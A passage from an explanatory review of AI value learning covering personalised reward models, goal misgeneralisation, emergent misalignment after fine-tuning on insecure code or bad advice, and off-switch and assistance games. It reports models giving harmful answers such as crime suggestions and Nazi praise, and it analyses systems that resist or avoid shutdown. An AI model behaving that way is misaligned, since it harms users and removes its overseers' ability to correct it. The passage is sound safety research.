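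The two groups disagree on half of all pairs, so a learner that knows nothing about the user can get 75% right. Users in this test never make mistakes, so a single comparison on which the groups disagree shows which group a user is in. After n random comparisons, there is a 1 in 2^n chance that the groups agree on all of them, in which case an ideal learner still gets 75% right.

| Comparisons | Neural process (% correct) | Ideal learner (% correct) |
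|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.2 | 75 |
| 1 | 80.0 | 87.5 |
| 3 | 88.2 | 96.9 |
| 5 | 93.6 | 99.2 |
| 10 | 97.2 | 99.98 |

The neural process learned quickly, but it needed five comparisons where an ideal learner would need two or three. Averaging probably accounts for some of the difference, because uninformative comparisons dilute the informative one. Choosing comparisons on which the groups disagree would help much more, since one would then be enough. The problem was also about as easy as possible, with only one bit to learn. In the test with real text, there were again two kinds of simulated users, those who chose the more helpful answer and those who chose the more honest one.

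*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives the hidden variable more structure. It learns several basic reward functions that all users share, then infers how much weight a new user gives to each. Like BASIS, it can't represent a preference that depends on something outside this shared set.

### Are comparisons enough for an unfamiliar person?

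Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) argue in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* that comparisons alone can't support in-context adaptation to people unlike those in the training data, even with unlimited examples and an expressive network. They claim that adding response times solves the problem. If they are right about comparisons, the methods above have this limit however many comparisons they use.

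Their proof concerns a very simple network, a transformer with one layer of linear attention. It assumes that a person's reward is a weighted sum of known features and that her choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. The network effectively calculates

m = average of (answer × difference in features)

estimated weights = U × m

where the answer is +1 or −1 and U is a matrix fixed in training.

Suppose the only feature is sweetness, and one dessert in each pair is always one unit sweeter than the other. A person who gives sweetness a weight of 1 picks the sweeter dessert 73.1% of the time, so m is 0.731 − 0.269 = 0.462. A person with a weight of 3 picks it 95.3% of the time, so m is 0.905. The second person's weight is three times as large, but her m is less than twice as large, so no single value of U works for both people. If U is 2.16, which is right for the first person, the network gives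 the second a weight of 1.96 and predicts that she will pick the sweeter dessert 87.7% of the time instead of 95.3%.

But the choices themselves do contain the answer. If we know how often she picks the sweeter dessert, we can calculate her weight as

weight = ln(share of sweeter choices / share of less sweet choices)

For the second person this is ln(0.953 / 0.047), which is 3. Ordinary logistic regression does the same for many features. It finds the weights that make the observed choices most probable, and it recovers the true weights if there are enough comparisons and they vary every feature independently of the others. It needs no prior over people, so it works just as well for someone unlike anyone in the training data.

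The proof therefore shows that one simple network can't extract information that the comparisons contain. A single answer reveals only the direction of a preference, as Sun and colleagues say, but in their model people make mistakes, and how often they make them reveals the preference's strength. The theorem is also narrower than their conclusion. It shows only that for some populations and features, the network gets some person's choice probabilities wrong. In the dessert example, the network would still predict the favourite correctly every time. Larger transformers have fewer restrictions, and Sun and colleagues cite work showing that transformers can carry out gradient descent, a standard way of fitting a logistic regression.

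Response times do make the calculation easier. The researchers model a decision as a random walk that drifts towards the preferred option and ends when it reaches either of two boundaries. The drift is faster when the preference is stronger, so strong preferences produce quick answers. In this model,

difference in reward = ½ × average answer / average response time

For the second person, the average answer is 0.905 and the average time is 0.151 units, so the formula again gives 3. The ratio of average answer to average time is proportional to her weight, so a fixed matrix can decode it. But the formula requires averages for each pair. Sun and colleagues' proof gets them from many people with identical preferences who all answer the same question, which makes it poorly suited to learning about one person.

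They also trained the simple network and GPT-2, a language model from 2019, on simulated choices. Without response times, GPT-2 predicted 92.5% of choices for people from the training population but only 69.4% for people from a different one. With response times, the figures were 90.5% and 87.5%. The simulated times came from the same random walk that the theory assumes, so these results are close to a best case for using response times. Even so, the drop to 69.4% shows that a trained network can fail to learn what logistic regression could in principle learn from the same kind of data.

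The test with real data used the food choices of 42 people. Each question offered two pairs of foods, and the participant received one food at random from the pair she picked. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions for participants left out of training.

| Comparisons | Choices only | Choices and response times |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 58.1 | 60.5 |
| 8 | 62.5 | 66.7 |
| 16 | 63.1 | 70.5 |

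Response times helped more as the number of comparisons grew. But the network also received each participant's ratings of the foods, so it had a lot of information about her tastes before the first comparison. The researchers acknowledge that response times can be hard to measure reliably. That difficulty seems especially likely with chatbot answers, because people may spend most of the time reading two long texts.

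### Similarity as a prior

How much a system learns from one answer also depends on what it considers similar. If someone tells a household robot that stealing sweets is wrong, the robot should conclude that stealing a bicycle is wrong too, but not that eating sweets is. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2024) tests whether systems learn values faster when they judge similarity the way people do.

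Researchers wrote descriptions of 50 actions, such as picking up illegal items at the post office, and asked people to rate how similar the actions were. People also scored each action from 0 to 100 for ten values, including morality, honesty and fairness. A simple learning program received a table of similarities from one of several language models. At each of 1,000 steps, it chose one of ten available actions and received a noisy version of that action's score. It used the similarity table to guess the scores of other actions, so the table acted as a prior. The program practised on 25 of the actions, then chose among the other 25 without further feedback.

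The program did better on the new actions when a model's similarities matched people's more closely. For morality, the rank correlation between this match and the average score was 0.63. It rose to 0.77 when the researchers counted only similarities between old and new actions, which makes sense because the program uses those to apply what it learned from old actions to new ones.

Wynn and colleagues also say that human-like similarities make learning safer, but the evidence is mixed. During practice, models with more human-like similarities earned higher scores for all ten values. For four of those values, including morality, these models also led the program to take slightly more bad actions.

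In a control test, the researchers used a table that treated actions as similar if their descriptions had the same number of letters. With this table, the program took 594 immoral actions in 1,000 steps, compared with 38 when it used people's similarity ratings. When the aim was to find long descriptions, the letter-counting table did better. Human-like similarities are therefore a good prior for learning human values because they suit that task, but they would be a poor prior for many other tasks.

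This is less informative about individuals. The scores were averages over 20 raters, all English-speaking internet users in the United States, so the program was learning values that people broadly share. Human-like similarities did not significantly help it predict how difficult new actions would be. Wynn and colleagues suspect this is because difficulty depends on the person. If so, a shared sense of similarity may be least useful for learning the preferences that personalisation is supposed to capture.

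The program also received 1,000 rounds of feedback, far too many to count as few-shot learning. When the researchers gave the morality task to nine chatbots, most averaged fewer than one immoral action. Performance was already so close to the maximum that the test is little use for judging whether better representations would help current systems.

### The cost to unusual users

A prior learned from a population helps typical users at the expense of unusual ones, even if it describes the population perfectly, as in the earlier example with 1,024 goals. Suppose 95% of users want concise answers and 5% want detailed ones, and each comparison reflects a user's true preference with probability 0.75. A system using these figures starts with odds of 19 to 1 against a user wanting detail, and each comparison favouring detail multiplies the odds of detail by 3. Detail becomes the more likely preference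 only when comparisons favouring it outnumber the others by at least three.

The table shows how often the system reaches the right conclusion, compared with one that starts with even odds and picks at random when the answers are tied.

| Comparisons | Informed prior: wants concise answers (%) | Informed prior: wants detail (%) | Informed prior: average user (%) | Even odds: any user (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
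| 0 | 100 | 0 | 95 | 50 |
| 4 | 99.6 | 31.6 | 96.2 | 84.4 |
| 8 | 99.6 | 67.9 | 98.0 | 92.9 |
| 16 | 99.8 | 92.0 | 99.4 | 98.3 |

With eight comparisons, the informed prior cuts accuracy from 93% to 68% for people who want detail. A developer who looked only at the average would still prefer this prior, because it raises average accuracy from 93% to 98%.

Most results in this section are averages of this kind, so they don't show how unusual users fared. The clearest sign that such users may fare worse comes from the simulation by Sun and colleagues, in which GPT-2's accuracy fell by 23 points for people from a new population. The drop was smaller for real food choices. With 16 comparisons and no response times, accuracy was 67.5% for people like those in the training data and 63.1% for the others.

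FSPO's training data may make the problem worse. Singh and colleagues measured how much their invented users disagreed with one another and generated new data when the disagreement was too high, because a model can't transfer lessons between users who have nothing in common. But this gave the model less practice with people whose tastes differ sharply from everyone else's. In the film-review test, FSPO won 80.4% of the time for the kinds of user it had trained on and 73.6% for new combinations of the same traits. Plain prompting fell further, from 69.1% to 59.1%, so the new combinations were probably harder for any method.

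More data from the user doesn't always help. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) tested several reward-modeling methods on five simulated users, each defined by a different weighting of ten existing reward models. Two of the methods became less accurate at predicting a new user's preferences after adapting to 50 of that user's comparisons. The paper's own method improved, which suggests that the problem was how the other two adapted rather than the comparisons themselves. Five simulated users are too few to show how common such declines are.

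Some newer methods try to leave more room for individuals. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) trains a language model to behave differently for each inferred type of user, as a remedy for the usual bias towards majority preferences. *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (2026), which predicts which research proposals a particular scientist will prefer, starts from the population's weights and adds a personal correction:

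personal weights = population weights + correction

The correction starts at zero and changes as the scientist makes more comparisons. If the same kind of mistake recurs, the system can also add a rule for that person, such as a condition under which a criterion matters more. It keeps the rule only if the rule improves predictions overall without making any correct ones wrong. A scientist with unusual preferences still starts with the population's weights, so the first few recommendations she gets will probably be poor, but her later comparisons can move the system as far from the average as needed.

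A system can also ask some people more questions than others. In the example of concise and detailed answers, going from 8 to 16 comparisons adds only 0.2 points of accuracy for a typical user but 24 points for an unusual one. The system can't identify unusual users in advance, but it can keep asking when someone's answers repeatedly differ from its predictions.

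## When examples fit several objectives, which one does a trained network adopt?

A system can predict correctly what a user wants and still pursue something else, because the objective it acts on comes from its own training. That training makes rewarded behaviour more likely. If two objectives lead to the same behaviour in every training situation, reward doesn't favour either, and the difference appears only when conditions change. An observer who can't tell whether a walker wants coffee or tea can keep both possibilities open, but an agent has to act, and its inductive bias then determines which objective its behaviour fits.

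### A coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated this with CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of each level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns points only by reaching a coin, which is worth 10. The researchers put the coin at the right-hand end of every training level, so going right also led to the coin. When they then moved the coin to random places, the trained agent still avoided obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

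They call this *goal misgeneralisation*. In new conditions, an agent keeps its skills but uses them to pursue an unintended goal. The reward function was correct throughout, unlike the faulty scores that misled the towel-folding robot.

Counting collected coins can hide the problem, because an agent running to the right often touches the coin by accident. In the replication *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The trained agent did not seek out the coin, so the small difference may only mean that it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

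When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent missed it much less often. If an agent that ignores the coin still gets it about 55% of the time, it misses it in 45% of the varied levels and loses roughly 0.9% of the available reward (0.02 × 0.45), which is a weak training signal. But 2% is still many examples, since the replication used 100,000 training levels, and 2% of those would be 2,000. By comparison, an ideal observer watching a perfect player could tell the two goals apart after one level with a moved coin.

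In another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), placing the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level during training was enough for agents to learn to collect it wherever it was. The intended goal was harder to teach in a maze. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner, and it learned to go to that corner. When they varied the cheese's position within an area around the corner, the agent kept relying on location until the area was quite large, even though going to the corner no longer always worked.

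These agents favoured places over objects, while the infants in Woodward's experiment did the reverse. Langosco and colleagues expect a network to adopt a stand-in goal if that goal depends on simpler features than the intended one or comes up more often. In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line, then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Nothing in training favoured colour over shape, so the preference came from the network and the training method, and it acted like a prior that nobody had chosen.

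An agent may not have a single objective. One part of the CoinRun agent chose actions, and another, the critic, estimated future reward. The critic gave its highest values to positions beside the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got that far.

Langosco and colleagues apply Bayes' rule to such an agent's behaviour to decide whether it has a goal. They compare how probable its path would be under a mixture of possible goals and under a mixture of aimless programs. In a small grid, they calculated a probability of 0.9999 that an agent that kept going to its goal's old location was goal-directed, and 0.07 for an agent that got stuck when it started somewhere new. The method needs a prior over goals, and the researchers acknowledge that a useful one is hard to define for large environments.

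### Insecure code and bad advice

The CoinRun agents learned only from the game. A large language model learns from an enormous amount of text in *pretraining*, before it is trained for a particular job, so it starts that later training with much richer priors.

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues briefly trained GPT-4o further, a process called *fine-tuning*, on 6,000 requests for Python code. The answers contained security flaws that users had not requested and were not warned about. Afterwards, the model also behaved badly on questions unrelated to code. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) mentions praise for Nazis, lies about facts and dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this spread *emergent misalignment*.

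Two control datasets showed that the flawed code was not enough to cause the misalignment. In one, the answers to the same requests were secure. In the other, the answers had the same flaws, but the user had asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither dataset made the model broadly misaligned.

Dubiński and colleagues later found a limit to the second result. GPT-4.1, trained on the flawed code with an innocent purpose, gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When they worded the questions like the training requests, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero either way, and GPT-4o reached only 0.3%. An innocent purpose therefore greatly reduces the spread of misalignment but doesn't always eliminate it.

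The effect also occurs with training data other than code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced it at OpenAI with incorrect advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, using 6,000 questions for each. Every set of incorrect answers caused broad misalignment, but correct answers to the same questions did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, GPT-4o trained on bad advice about cars suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

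The rate of harmful answers varies widely. Wang and colleagues cite tests by Edward Turner and colleagues in which a model with 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers to 40% of unrelated questions. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured 4.5% for Olmo 3.1, an open model that they trained on bad medical advice. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) cites a test in which training Qwen3-32B on insecure code did not cause misaligned answers.

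### Do the examples select a character?

Flawed code could come from someone who wants to harm people, from someone who is malicious only when writing code, or from a careful assistant who made a mistake.

The *persona selection model*, which researchers at Anthropic set out in 2026, explains why training might favour the first of these. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes it as the view that a language model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. A malicious or sarcastic character is more likely to write insecure code than a competent assistant is, so fine-tuning on that code shifts the language model towards characters like these, and it picks up their other habits too.

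We can illustrate this with invented numbers. Suppose the model starts with a probability of 0.001 for a general villain, 0.000001 for a villain only around code, and the rest for a careful assistant. The probability of writing flawed code without a warning is 0.8 for either villain and 0.02 for the assistant. Each such answer multiplies the odds of either villain relative to the assistant by 40. After three such answers, the general villain has a probability of 0.98.

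More flawed code won't change the odds between the two villains, because both are equally likely to write it. The odds stay at 1,000 to 1 in favour of the general villain, which is far more common in stories. If the user asked for the flaws in order to teach a class, all three characters would supply them, so the probabilities would hardly change. A network doesn't carry out this calculation explicitly, but the example shows how a few narrow answers could have broad effects, and why the purpose of a request matters.

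Good answers in conversation would distinguish between the villains. Suppose a general villain is half as likely to give one as either of the others. After 20 good answers and 10 pieces of flawed code, the villain who is malicious only around code has a probability of about 0.999. Mixing harmless data into the training set would then confine the bad behaviour to code without removing it.

Dubiński and colleagues observed something very similar. They trained GPT-4o on a mixture of the insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, then tested it on unrelated questions. It gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture. But when they asked for answers in a format resembling code, the rate was 25.0% for that mixture and 22.3% for one with only 20% insecure code. In another test, they trained models on ordinary recipes and a smaller number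 of poisonous fish recipes. Questions on general subjects produced no misaligned answers, but some questions about the sea did.

Wang and colleagues also found evidence inside the models, using a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. They trained it on GPT-4o's activity while the model processed pretraining text, then looked for features that became more active after training on bad advice. One responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding this feature to the original model's activity made its answers misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed the misalignment. Several other influential features concerned sarcasm.

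The researchers also trained reasoning models by reinforcement learning, and rewarding incorrect answers still caused broad misalignment. The models' written reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona. A score carries much less information than an answer to copy, so the models had probably learned the broader pattern before this training.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the source of these features. Strengthening single features in four open models raised misalignment to as much as 62%. They searched a million web documents for text related to the features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers based on the same content did, which shows that the form of the examples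 matters as well as their content. A model may need training on answers in the villain's voice, since a story about a villain doesn't imply that the Assistant is one.

### Objections to the character explanation

Li and colleagues argue that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation from training data and can be explained without characters. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far a model's representation of each of 822 test questions was from that of the average training question. After fine-tuning, the model gave less harmful answers to questions further from the training data. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, which is strong evidence that the damage is uneven and partly predictable. However, they grouped the questions into bins of up to 20 and reported the best-performing layer of each model, so the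 figure overstates how well distance predicts the answer to a single question.

Changing only the format of the training data, by rewriting bad advice as code or insecure code as advice, also lowered the misalignment rate by 52.5% on average. If bad medical advice were simply evidence of a villainous character, it should be evidence of one in either format.

Their most direct test compared models fine-tuned on insecure code with models whose prompts contained either an instruction to be evil or eight examples of evil answers. The table gives the correlation between distance and harm for four models.

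| Model | Fine-tuned | Told to be evil | Shown eight evil answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.856 | −0.079 | +0.228 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | −0.644 | −0.280 | −0.005 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | −0.645 | −0.663 | +0.773 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −0.836 | +0.693 | +0.720 |

Li and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning does not give a model a general evil persona. The averages support this conclusion, but the result for Olmo does not, because instructing the model to be evil produced the same pattern as fine-tuning. A prompted character is also only a rough stand-in for one that a model acquires in training.

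These findings are strong evidence against a single villain who behaves the same way everywhere. They are weaker evidence against characters tied to a context, which Dubiński and colleagues use to explain their own results. But that version is harder to test, because some context-bound character can account for almost any pattern of behaviour, just as some planner can account for any order in the café. The explanation is useful only if it predicts which contexts will matter, and Li and colleagues' distance measure already predicts some of this without reference to characters.

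Other researchers see gaps too. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) points out that the persona selection model doesn't predict how coherent the new character will be. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* proposes that harmful fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to keep its characters distinct. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) defends a version of the character account but describes two alternative explanations that don't require a character. In one, training on a harmful feature also affects features that the model stores close to it. In the other, the fine-tuned model follows instructions more readily and perceives hostile intent in the prompt.

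All of these accounts are consistent with the idea that pretraining determines much of what a network learns from a narrow set of examples. They differ on whether this influence comes from characters the network learned in pretraining or from looser associations.

### Changing what the text says about AI

If pretraining supplies the prior, developers might set it on purpose by changing the text. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. One version learned from ordinary web text, and another from text with most discussion of AI removed. For two more, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved either well or badly in high-stakes situations. The documents included news articles, research papers and stories.

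The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 situations with two possible actions. In one situation, the assistant has to design its successor and can make it loyal either to the official specification or to the assistant's own values. The synthetic documents had described situations similar to 2,671 of these. The other 1,503 came from a textbook that the documents did not cover. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any training as an assistant.

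| Pretraining text | Situations like those in the documents (%) | Situations from the textbook (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 | 40 |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51 | 40 |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9 | 6 |

The first column partly tests memory, because thousands of documents covered situations similar to each question. The fall from 40% to 6% in the second column is better evidence that the models learned something general. Still, the same language model wrote both sets of questions, and every question offered an aligned and a misaligned option. A model could do well by learning that AI assistants pick the option that sounds responsible.

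The evidence that stories about bad AI cause bad behaviour is weaker. Adding such documents raised the rate by only 6 points in the situations they covered and had no effect in the others. Removing discussion of AI had a larger effect, but the filter removed more than 9% of the pretraining text, including many technical articles, so the models may also have known less about the test situations.

The effect persisted after further training. Tice and colleagues trained all the models as assistants in the same way, first on more than two million example conversations and then on preference comparisons. When a prompt also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one trained on documents about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. Another 728 million tokens (word fragments) of harmless training on Python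 and multiple-choice questions left these differences largely intact. Training on the documents lowered scores on standard ability tests by 2 to 4 percentage points.

Developers may not need to pretrain a model from scratch. Without the extra prompt, models that had the good documents added only in the last 1% of pretraining had a rate of 15.2% after training as an assistant, close to the 13.2% for models that had them added throughout.

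After training as an assistant, the model first trained on text about badly behaved AI did better than the one first trained on ordinary text. This result doesn't fit a simple account in which each document shifts the prior and later training only weakens that shift. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train away if a model learns to represent it early.

Pretraining of this kind therefore looks like a workable way to set a prior over conduct, at least in small models. It is less certain that it sets a prior over objectives, because the questions measure which action a model predicts for an AI assistant in one step, and the models were too weak for long tasks that require pursuing a goal. The researchers trained only one model of each kind and did not use the reinforcement learning that is now common at leading companies.

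### How far a few examples reach

A better starting point did not protect the models against bad examples. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned all four on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless suggestions about extreme sports. All became broadly misaligned, and no version of the pretraining text consistently helped. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* tested models from 4 to 671 billion parameters and found that those with better initial behaviour degraded more (r = −0.60, p = 0.002), though this may reflect a general sensitivity to fine-tuning.

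A stronger prior for the careful assistant would probably not be enough. A few observations can overturn even a very strong prior, as with the walker's detours, and the training set contains thousands of examples. Changing what the examples imply about their author should work better, because they would no longer be evidence for a villain.

According to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that learning to hack rewards could make a model misaligned more broadly. This broader misalignment disappeared when they trained the model on documents that broke the association between reward hacking and bad behaviour.

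*Inoculation prompting* does something similar in fine-tuning, by adding an instruction that makes the bad behaviour an expected response. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction to answer trivia wrongly. When the same instruction appeared later, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 11.6% of the time if it had written the training answers itself, and 21.6% of the time if another model had written them. The instruction asked only for wrong trivia answers, so the training affected more than it was meant to even with inoculation prompting.

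This broad generalization can also help a developer. Wang and colleagues trained a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned through insecure code on secure code instead. After 35 steps of four examples each, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Correct health advice, which has nothing to do with code, lowered the rate to 0.5% in the same number of steps. With a strong prior, a small set of examples, good or bad, can affect behavior far beyond what the examples cover.

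Such repairs can also leave misalignment that ordinary questions don't reveal. Dubiński and colleagues gave misaligned GPT-4o models up to 10,000 examples of helpful conversation. Misaligned answers to ordinary questions almost disappeared, but the rate was about ten times higher, at 0.41%, when the format resembled the insecure code.

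## How far can built-in structure guide the design of AI objectives?

Because a few examples can have such wide effects, some researchers would fix part of the objective in advance, so that less of it depends on the examples. They disagree about whether to fix an account of how people choose, the system's uncertainty about what people want, a set of drives like those in the brain, or principles written in ordinary language.

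### Assumptions about people

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that we can't distinguish what people want from the mistakes they make by observing behaviour alone, so every designer has to assume something about one or the other. Filan describes the simplest assumption, that people share one goal and pursue it perfectly. Real people don't, and nobody knows their shortcomings well enough to write them all into a system.

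Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, point out that a list of known biases would depend on the current state of psychology, and that a missing bias could lead to wrong inferences. They suggest a more general constraint, *resource rationality*, which means that people make sensible use of limited time and attention. Suppose a shopper looks at three of the 50 kettles in a shop and buys the third. An observer who assumes perfect choice would conclude that she prefers it to the other 49, while one who assumes limited attention would conclude only that it was good enough and that she didn't think it worth looking further. The designer builds in the assumption about attention, and the system then learns from her purchases what she wants from a kettle.

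Even a rough assumption can make a large difference. Shah and colleagues' network inferred almost useless rewards unless it started from a model of a perfect planner.

A designer can also build in expectations about values. Kleiman-Weiner (2017) models how children could use a few noisy observations of other people's moral decisions to make judgements about new people and situations. The model builds in "meta-values" rather than particular values. These lead the learner to bring its values closer to those of others and to make them consistent with its own attachments and feelings. This shows how a little built-in structure could help a system learn values from few examples, but what such a system learns also depends heavily on whose decisions it observes.

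*Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* summarises a more ambitious plan that Armstrong has proposed. The plan starts from *partial preferences*, which are simple judgements that A is better than B, each tied to the mental model the person was using at the time. It sorts these judgements into levels, with a wish for a cigarette at the bottom, for example, and a wish not to want cigarettes one level up. It then combines them from the top down, updating the procedure after each level, to produce one utility function over whole histories of the world.

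Starting with higher-level preferences and working down suits a smoker who wants to quit. It works less well for a woman who loves her job but grew up believing that she ought not to want a career, because that belief is her higher-level preference. Starting with lower-level preferences would help her but not the smoker. Somebody has to choose the order, and people from different cultures may choose differently.

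Defenders of explicit assumptions can reply that every system makes assumptions, and that people can dispute them more easily when they are written down. This is a good reason to state assumptions openly, but it doesn't settle whose assumptions to use.

### An assistant that is unsure of its objective

A designer who doesn't want to choose people's values for them can make the system uncertain about those values. In an *assistance game*, a person and an AI system act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it. The designer fixes a prior over possible rewards and a model of how the person behaves under each one. The person's behaviour is then evidence of the actual reward, so the system has a reason to watch her, ask questions and accept corrections.

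In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked whether such a system would let a person switch it off. Their robot can act at once, bypassing the person; announce its plan and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off; or switch itself off, which is worth 0.

Suppose the robot assigns a 0.7 probability to an act being worth +10 to the person and a 0.3 probability to it being worth −20. The person knows which value is correct and will stop the robot if the act is bad.

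acting at once: 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1

deferring: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

The robot does better by deferring to the human, because it learns from her decision whether the act is good. It would gain nothing from a switch that worked at random. If lightning had an even chance of stopping the robot, waiting to see whether it struck would be worth 0.5, less than acting at once.

Ramachandran and Amir's rule is that an uncertain learner should do whatever is best for the average reward. This seems to favour acting here, because the average is 1. But the rule assumes that the learner can't find out more about the reward before it acts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that deferring to a rational person is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot gives some probability to both good and bad outcomes.

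Real people make mistakes, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car should not let a toddler travelling alone switch it off. Suppose the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the act is good or bad. Deferring is then worth 7 − 13e, which is more than 1 as long as e is below 46%. The table shows the same calculation for more confident robots.

| Robot's probability that the act is worth −20 | Value of acting | Value of deferring to someone who never errs | Error rate above which the robot acts alone |
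|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 7 | 46% |
| 0.1 | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 0.01 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 0% |

A confident robot tolerates much less human error. But *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) explains that more uncertainty isn't always better, because a very uncertain robot will keep asking for permission and get little done.

In the last row, the prior wrongly rules out −20. The robot calculates a value of 10 for both acting and waiting, so it acts if waiting has even a slight disadvantage. If the act is still harmful 30% of the time, acting is worth only 1 on average, and the person loses the 6 she would have gained from being able to stop it.

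A tiny probability is much better than zero when a learner has time to gather evidence, because a few observations can raise it. But a tiny probability of harm gives the robot little reason to defer, because the robot has to choose before it sees that evidence. In the first three rows, the gain from deferring is 20 times the probability of harm. If that probability is one in a million, the gain is 0.00002, so the loss from even a short delay could outweigh it.

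### When the prior or the reward is wrong

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows that the problem is more general. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is another name for assistance games.) In his example, a risky action is worth 2 − 52θ to a person, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only she knows which. A safe action is worth 1. One system in ten has a programming error that reverses a sign, so it calculates the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ. This is either 2 or 54, both more than 1, so the faulty system prefers the risky action whatever it believes about θ. Nothing the person says can change its choice, and it has no reason to obey an instruction to shut down.

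The error and θ = 1 occur together 5% of the time, and the person loses 50 each time, which lowers her average by 2.5. No other outcome is worth more than 2, so she is worse off on average with the system than without it.

Earlier theorems had shown that if a value-learning system has a correct posterior over a person's rewards, its departures from her instructions don't harm her on average. Carey argues that a wrong reward function or a wrong prior breaks this condition. The posterior then doesn't converge on the truth, so the system can ignore her instructions and leave her worse off. His counterexamples show that deference can fail, but not how often it will.

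He also considered several repairs. If the designer hard-codes the system to obey a shutdown instruction, the person can order the safe action and then a shutdown, for an average of 0.9. But the faulty system will avoid the situations in which the button works if it can. A large reward for shutting down makes the correct systems shut down too, so they accomplish nothing. Giving the system exactly the reward it would have received by continuing works if avoiding the button slightly lowers its reward, but fails if avoiding it slightly raises the reward.

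Carey recommends a small shutdown module, simple enough for programmers to verify, that works even when the rest of the system is badly wrong. The system must also have no incentive to remove or ignore the module. He considers this feasible within the assistance framework, but he doesn't provide a design.

A correct prior may not be enough either, if the system knows things that the person doesn't. Suppose a robot's sensors show that a fire alarm is false. A person who can only hear the alarm would reasonably stop the robot's work, so the robot might serve her better by not giving her the chance. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) finds that even a system that assists a perfectly rational person will sometimes avoid shutdown when both play optimally. Limited communication between them can even make the system defer less. *Human Control* (2023) proves that an assistance-game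 agent will shut down when it should if certain conditions hold, including that the agent knows everything the person observes and that the person never asks it to shut down unnecessarily.

### Building houses with an assistant

Most tests of assistance games used about ten possible goals or fewer. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant to help people build houses in a version of Minecraft, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Only the person can see the plan of the house. Both gain 1 point for each correct block and lose 1 for each wrong block. If every arrangement of blocks were equally likely, the assistant could infer nothing about the rest of a wall from its first few blocks, as in the oatmeal example. The assistant can help only because it has learned from other houses what houses are usually like.

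A standard reinforcement learning method learned to build almost nothing because most of its early guesses lost points. AssistanceZero instead trains a network to predict the person's actions and the rewards, then uses these predictions to search ahead for a good move. The table shows the results with a simulated person on houses that were not in the training set.

| Assistant | House completed (%) | Person's building actions | Assistant's share of the house (%) |
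|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8 | 200 | – |
| Best version of the standard method | 74.1 | 191 | 7.2 |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8 | 158 | 27.0 |

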